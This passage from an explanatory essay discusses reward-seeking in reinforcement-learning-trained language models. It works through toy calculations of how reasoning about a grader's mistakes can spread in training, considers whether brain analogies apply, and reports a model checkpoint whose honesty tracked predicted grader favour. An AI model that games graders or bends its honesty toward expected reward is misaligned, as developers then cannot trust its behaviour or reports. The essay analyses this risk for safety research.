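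Reward-seeking doesn't always lead to bad behavior. In a discussion of the blog post *Physics of RL*, its author pointed out that a model might work out what a *good* grader would reward and behave well even where no grader exists. But its good behavior would then depend on its beliefs about grading.

### What more reward signals would do

Developers can fix the coin problem by varying the coin's position during training. Varying the training environment may not fix reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward scores well in every training environment.

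A trait can spread in training without any reward for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a very simple policy, just a table of probabilities, with rewards that depended only on the quality of an action. The researchers gave some actions an irrelevant trait. It became more common when it went along with quality and less common when it went against it. They tracked the changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the simplest case, where answers become more common in proportion to their reward, the equation is

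$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,z)}{\bar r}.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average level of the trait and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 1% of its answers and about what its developers intend in the rest. Both approaches earn 1 point on the 98% of tasks that the grader scores correctly, but only reasoning about the grader earns the point on the other 2%. Reasoning about the grader therefore averages 1 point per task, and reasoning about the developers' intent averages 0.98. The first round of training raises the share of grader reasoning from 1% to just 1.02%, but the share reaches 7% after 100 rounds and over 99% after 500.

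Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. Varied training may be one source of pressure. *Physics of RL* proposes that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see how this could happen, suppose a model gets 1,000 practice episodes, split equally among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment succeeds with probability $n/(n+50)$ after $n$ episodes of practice. Working out what the grader rewards is harder to learn, succeeding with probability $n/(n+200)$, but practice in any environment counts toward $n$.

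| Environments | Practice for each trick | Success with a trick | Success by working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 10 | 100 | 67% | 83% |
| 100 | 10 | 17% | 83% |

The toy model in *Physics of RL* is more detailed, but it also assumes that skill at reward-seeking carries over between environments. If it didn't, success at working out what the grader rewards would fall to 33% with ten environments, and training would favor the tricks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related argument that training may reinforce a single goal more often if it applies in every situation.

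But working out what the developers intend is also a general strategy, and so is arithmetic, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* noted. The graders' mistakes, rather than variety alone, favor reward-seeking over good intentions, as in the example with a 2% error rate.

Adding reward signals can help or hurt. A second check on the same answers could catch some of the original grader's mistakes and reduce what a model gains by reasoning about grading. A hundred new tasks, each with its own slightly flawed grader, would make tricks that work on only one grader less useful and favor a general strategy for exploiting all of them. This risk complicates Chen and Macosko's comparison with the brain. A mouse has many drives but can't reason about how its hypothalamus works, so adding another drive doesn't teach it a general skill of exploiting its reward signals. For a language model, more signals are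 safer if they are also more accurate. Developers could also keep some signals out of training and use them to test what the model has learned.

### Do lessons from brains apply to language models?

In Asterisk, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which signals should drive learning. He expects neuroscience to contribute most to that question. He also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain if large language models can become generally intelligent without an explicit world model or continuous learning.

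Marblestone reports that Byrnes thinks today's language models won't scale to true general intelligence and that developers will turn to a more brain-like design. That prediction looks weaker in late 2026 than when he reported it. Language models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and as agents they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may still fall short of people in some ways, but developers have less reason to expect to abandon the approach. Marblestone's statement that researchers have neglected training signals is also somewhat out of date, given the work on rubrics, probes and automatic checks.

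His observation that no current AI learns fully continuously has held up better. Developers generally release models with fixed weights, though an agent can save notes and read them later. A released model's objective therefore can't drift through further training the way an animal's learned values can. Evidence from animals on when to stop or gate learning would matter more if developers let models keep learning after release.

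The comparison also calls for caution because a language model learns from human writing how a kind or honest person behaves, and can imitate that behavior before receiving any reward for it. A mouse has no such text to imitate, so it needs a drive to care for pups. The design of human social instincts may therefore matter little for a model that mostly imitates people.

Reinforcement learning makes the comparison more relevant. Byrnes extends his argument about scheming to language models only if their abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning, and Højmark and colleagues report that leading developers are using much more of it. The late o3 checkpoint was trained on the same kind of human text as the early one, but its honesty depended far more on what it predicted the grader would favor. At least in that run, having learned a good deal about human values did not stop the reward from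 changing what the model acted on.
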